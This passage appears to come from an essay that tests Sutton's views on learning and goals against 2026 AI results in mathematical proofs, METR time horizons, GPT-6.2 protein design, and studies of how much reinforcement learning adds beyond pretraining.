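The most striking results have been in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even roughly the best solution to certain puzzles. The release included a version for the proof-checking program Lean. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed in November. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only mimic what people say, because nobody had proved either statement before.

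Large language models provide the least evidence about Sutton's claim that the empirical world has to be learned. He told Sequoia Capital that people already know what each step in a proof does, and that the proof assistant Lean can calculate where it leads. He thinks AI systems still lack the ability to learn how the world works and then plan with that knowledge. He said, seemingly unsure, that there were no examples of this, and Javed added that there were none in which the system had discovered its own abstractions. Dupoux and colleagues cite MuZero, a game-playing system whose learned simulation could fully replace the real environment in Go and video games. MuZero seems to be a counterexample to Sutton's statement, though not clearly to Javed's.

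Software tasks give a better test of whether models can respond to surprise. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, report that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. A programmer meets plenty of unexpected errors in 27 hours of work. A model that ignored them would rarely finish such a task, so these models must be adjusting to what they find, even though their weights stay the same.

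The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's own estimates support this. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is much less than 27 hours.

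Models also do worse when success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give Sutton's second premise some support, because progress has been fastest where someone can specify the right answer and reward it. But the models may lack practice at judgement for other reasons, and people also find it hard to agree on what good philosophy is.

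Proteins are the best test of the claim about the empirical world, because whether a protein attaches to its target in the laboratory doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins with only reasoning and code. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the laboratory figures. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate shapes that might fit them. A specialised model then proposed sequences of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and others helped to choose which designs to make. Of the 322 candidates tested, 35 attached to their targets, including 18 for one target and only one for another.

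In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed the sequences itself, starting from the shapes of small proteins already known to work. Of its designs, 75 of 88 attached to one target and 8 of 59 to another. When it used three new shapes, 14 of 107 designs succeeded.

The specialised models contributed to the success of the first experiment, and memory may explain part of the second, because biologists have published a great many proteins. But for one new structure, GPT-6.2 produced two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching, which simple copying wouldn't explain. GPT-6.2 is still clearly weak at some tasks, such as predicting the complete structure of a protein.

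GPT-6.2 has never handled a protein and learned about them only from data that people had collected, yet its designs succeeded far more often than random sequences would. So a model can acquire knowledge of the physical world from records of people's encounters with it. Sutton could reply that someone had to do the experiments, and that laboratory tests, not the model, showed which designs worked. Both points are true, but they concern where knowledge comes from and how to check it, and they don't show that the model lacks it.

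### Which training made the difference

These results don't settle whether intelligence requires a goal, because the models were trained both to predict text and to earn rewards on tasks. The results are therefore compatible with the view that goals are essential and with the view that prediction is enough.

The timing of recent progress suggests that rewards matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. But reasoning models also write much more before they answer, and companies were improving other things at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

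Patel gives a reason to think that text matters at least as much. Nobody could have trained a network from scratch to write whole applications using only rewards, because a network that outputs random symbols would almost never produce a working program to reward. A reward that shows only whether the program passed its tests also provides at most one bit of information, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long. In pretraining, a text of the same length provides 10,000 corrections. Most of what a model knows about chemistry or French therefore probably came from text, but the reward can still matter a lot if it determines how the model uses that knowledge.

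A cleaner approach is to compare the same model before and after rewarded training. Yang Yue and colleagues did this for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The versions with rewarded training did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the pretrained versions solved more of the problems when each had many attempts.

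Suppose a pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem each time it tries. In 300 independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If rewarded training raises a model's small chance of solving a problem to 50% per attempt, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution before. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. However, a model given hundreds of attempts can also guess a short numerical answer by luck, so a correct answer doesn't always show that it could solve the problem. Also, people wouldn't usually call someone intelligent for giving the right answer after 299 wrong ones, because finding the right approach at the first attempt is a large part of what they mean by intelligence.

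Longer training may do more. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning for much longer solved some problems that its pretrained version never solved, however many attempts it had. Neither experiment shows how far the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning has shifted in the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger and have had more of both.

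Simpler systems avoid the confound. The Othello model learned to represent the board without rewarded training. Yildirim and Paul also describe a model from Meta that learned only to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and whose activations then revealed roughly how the proteins fold. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned Go and chess from rewarded play, given the rules but no human games.

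A pretrained network can translate a sentence or continue a proof before anyone rewards it for doing so, which is hard to explain if it hasn't learned anything yet. Someone who thinks learning requires goals could still say that learning begins only with the first reward, but this is no more convincing here than it was for the agents that wandered through Richens and colleagues' environment before they had any goals.
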